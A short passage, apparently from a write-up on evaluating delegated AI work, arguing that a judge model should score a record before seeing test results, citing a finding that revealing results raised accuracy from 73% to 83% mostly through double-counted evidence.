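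Whoever reads the record should score it before learning whether the artifact passed its tests. When Yan and colleagues told the large judge the test result, its scores alone became better at predicting which runs were good, rising from 73% to 83% on the same measure. But most of that gain came from the test result, which the delegator already had, so a delegator that counted both the result and such a score would count the same evidence twice.
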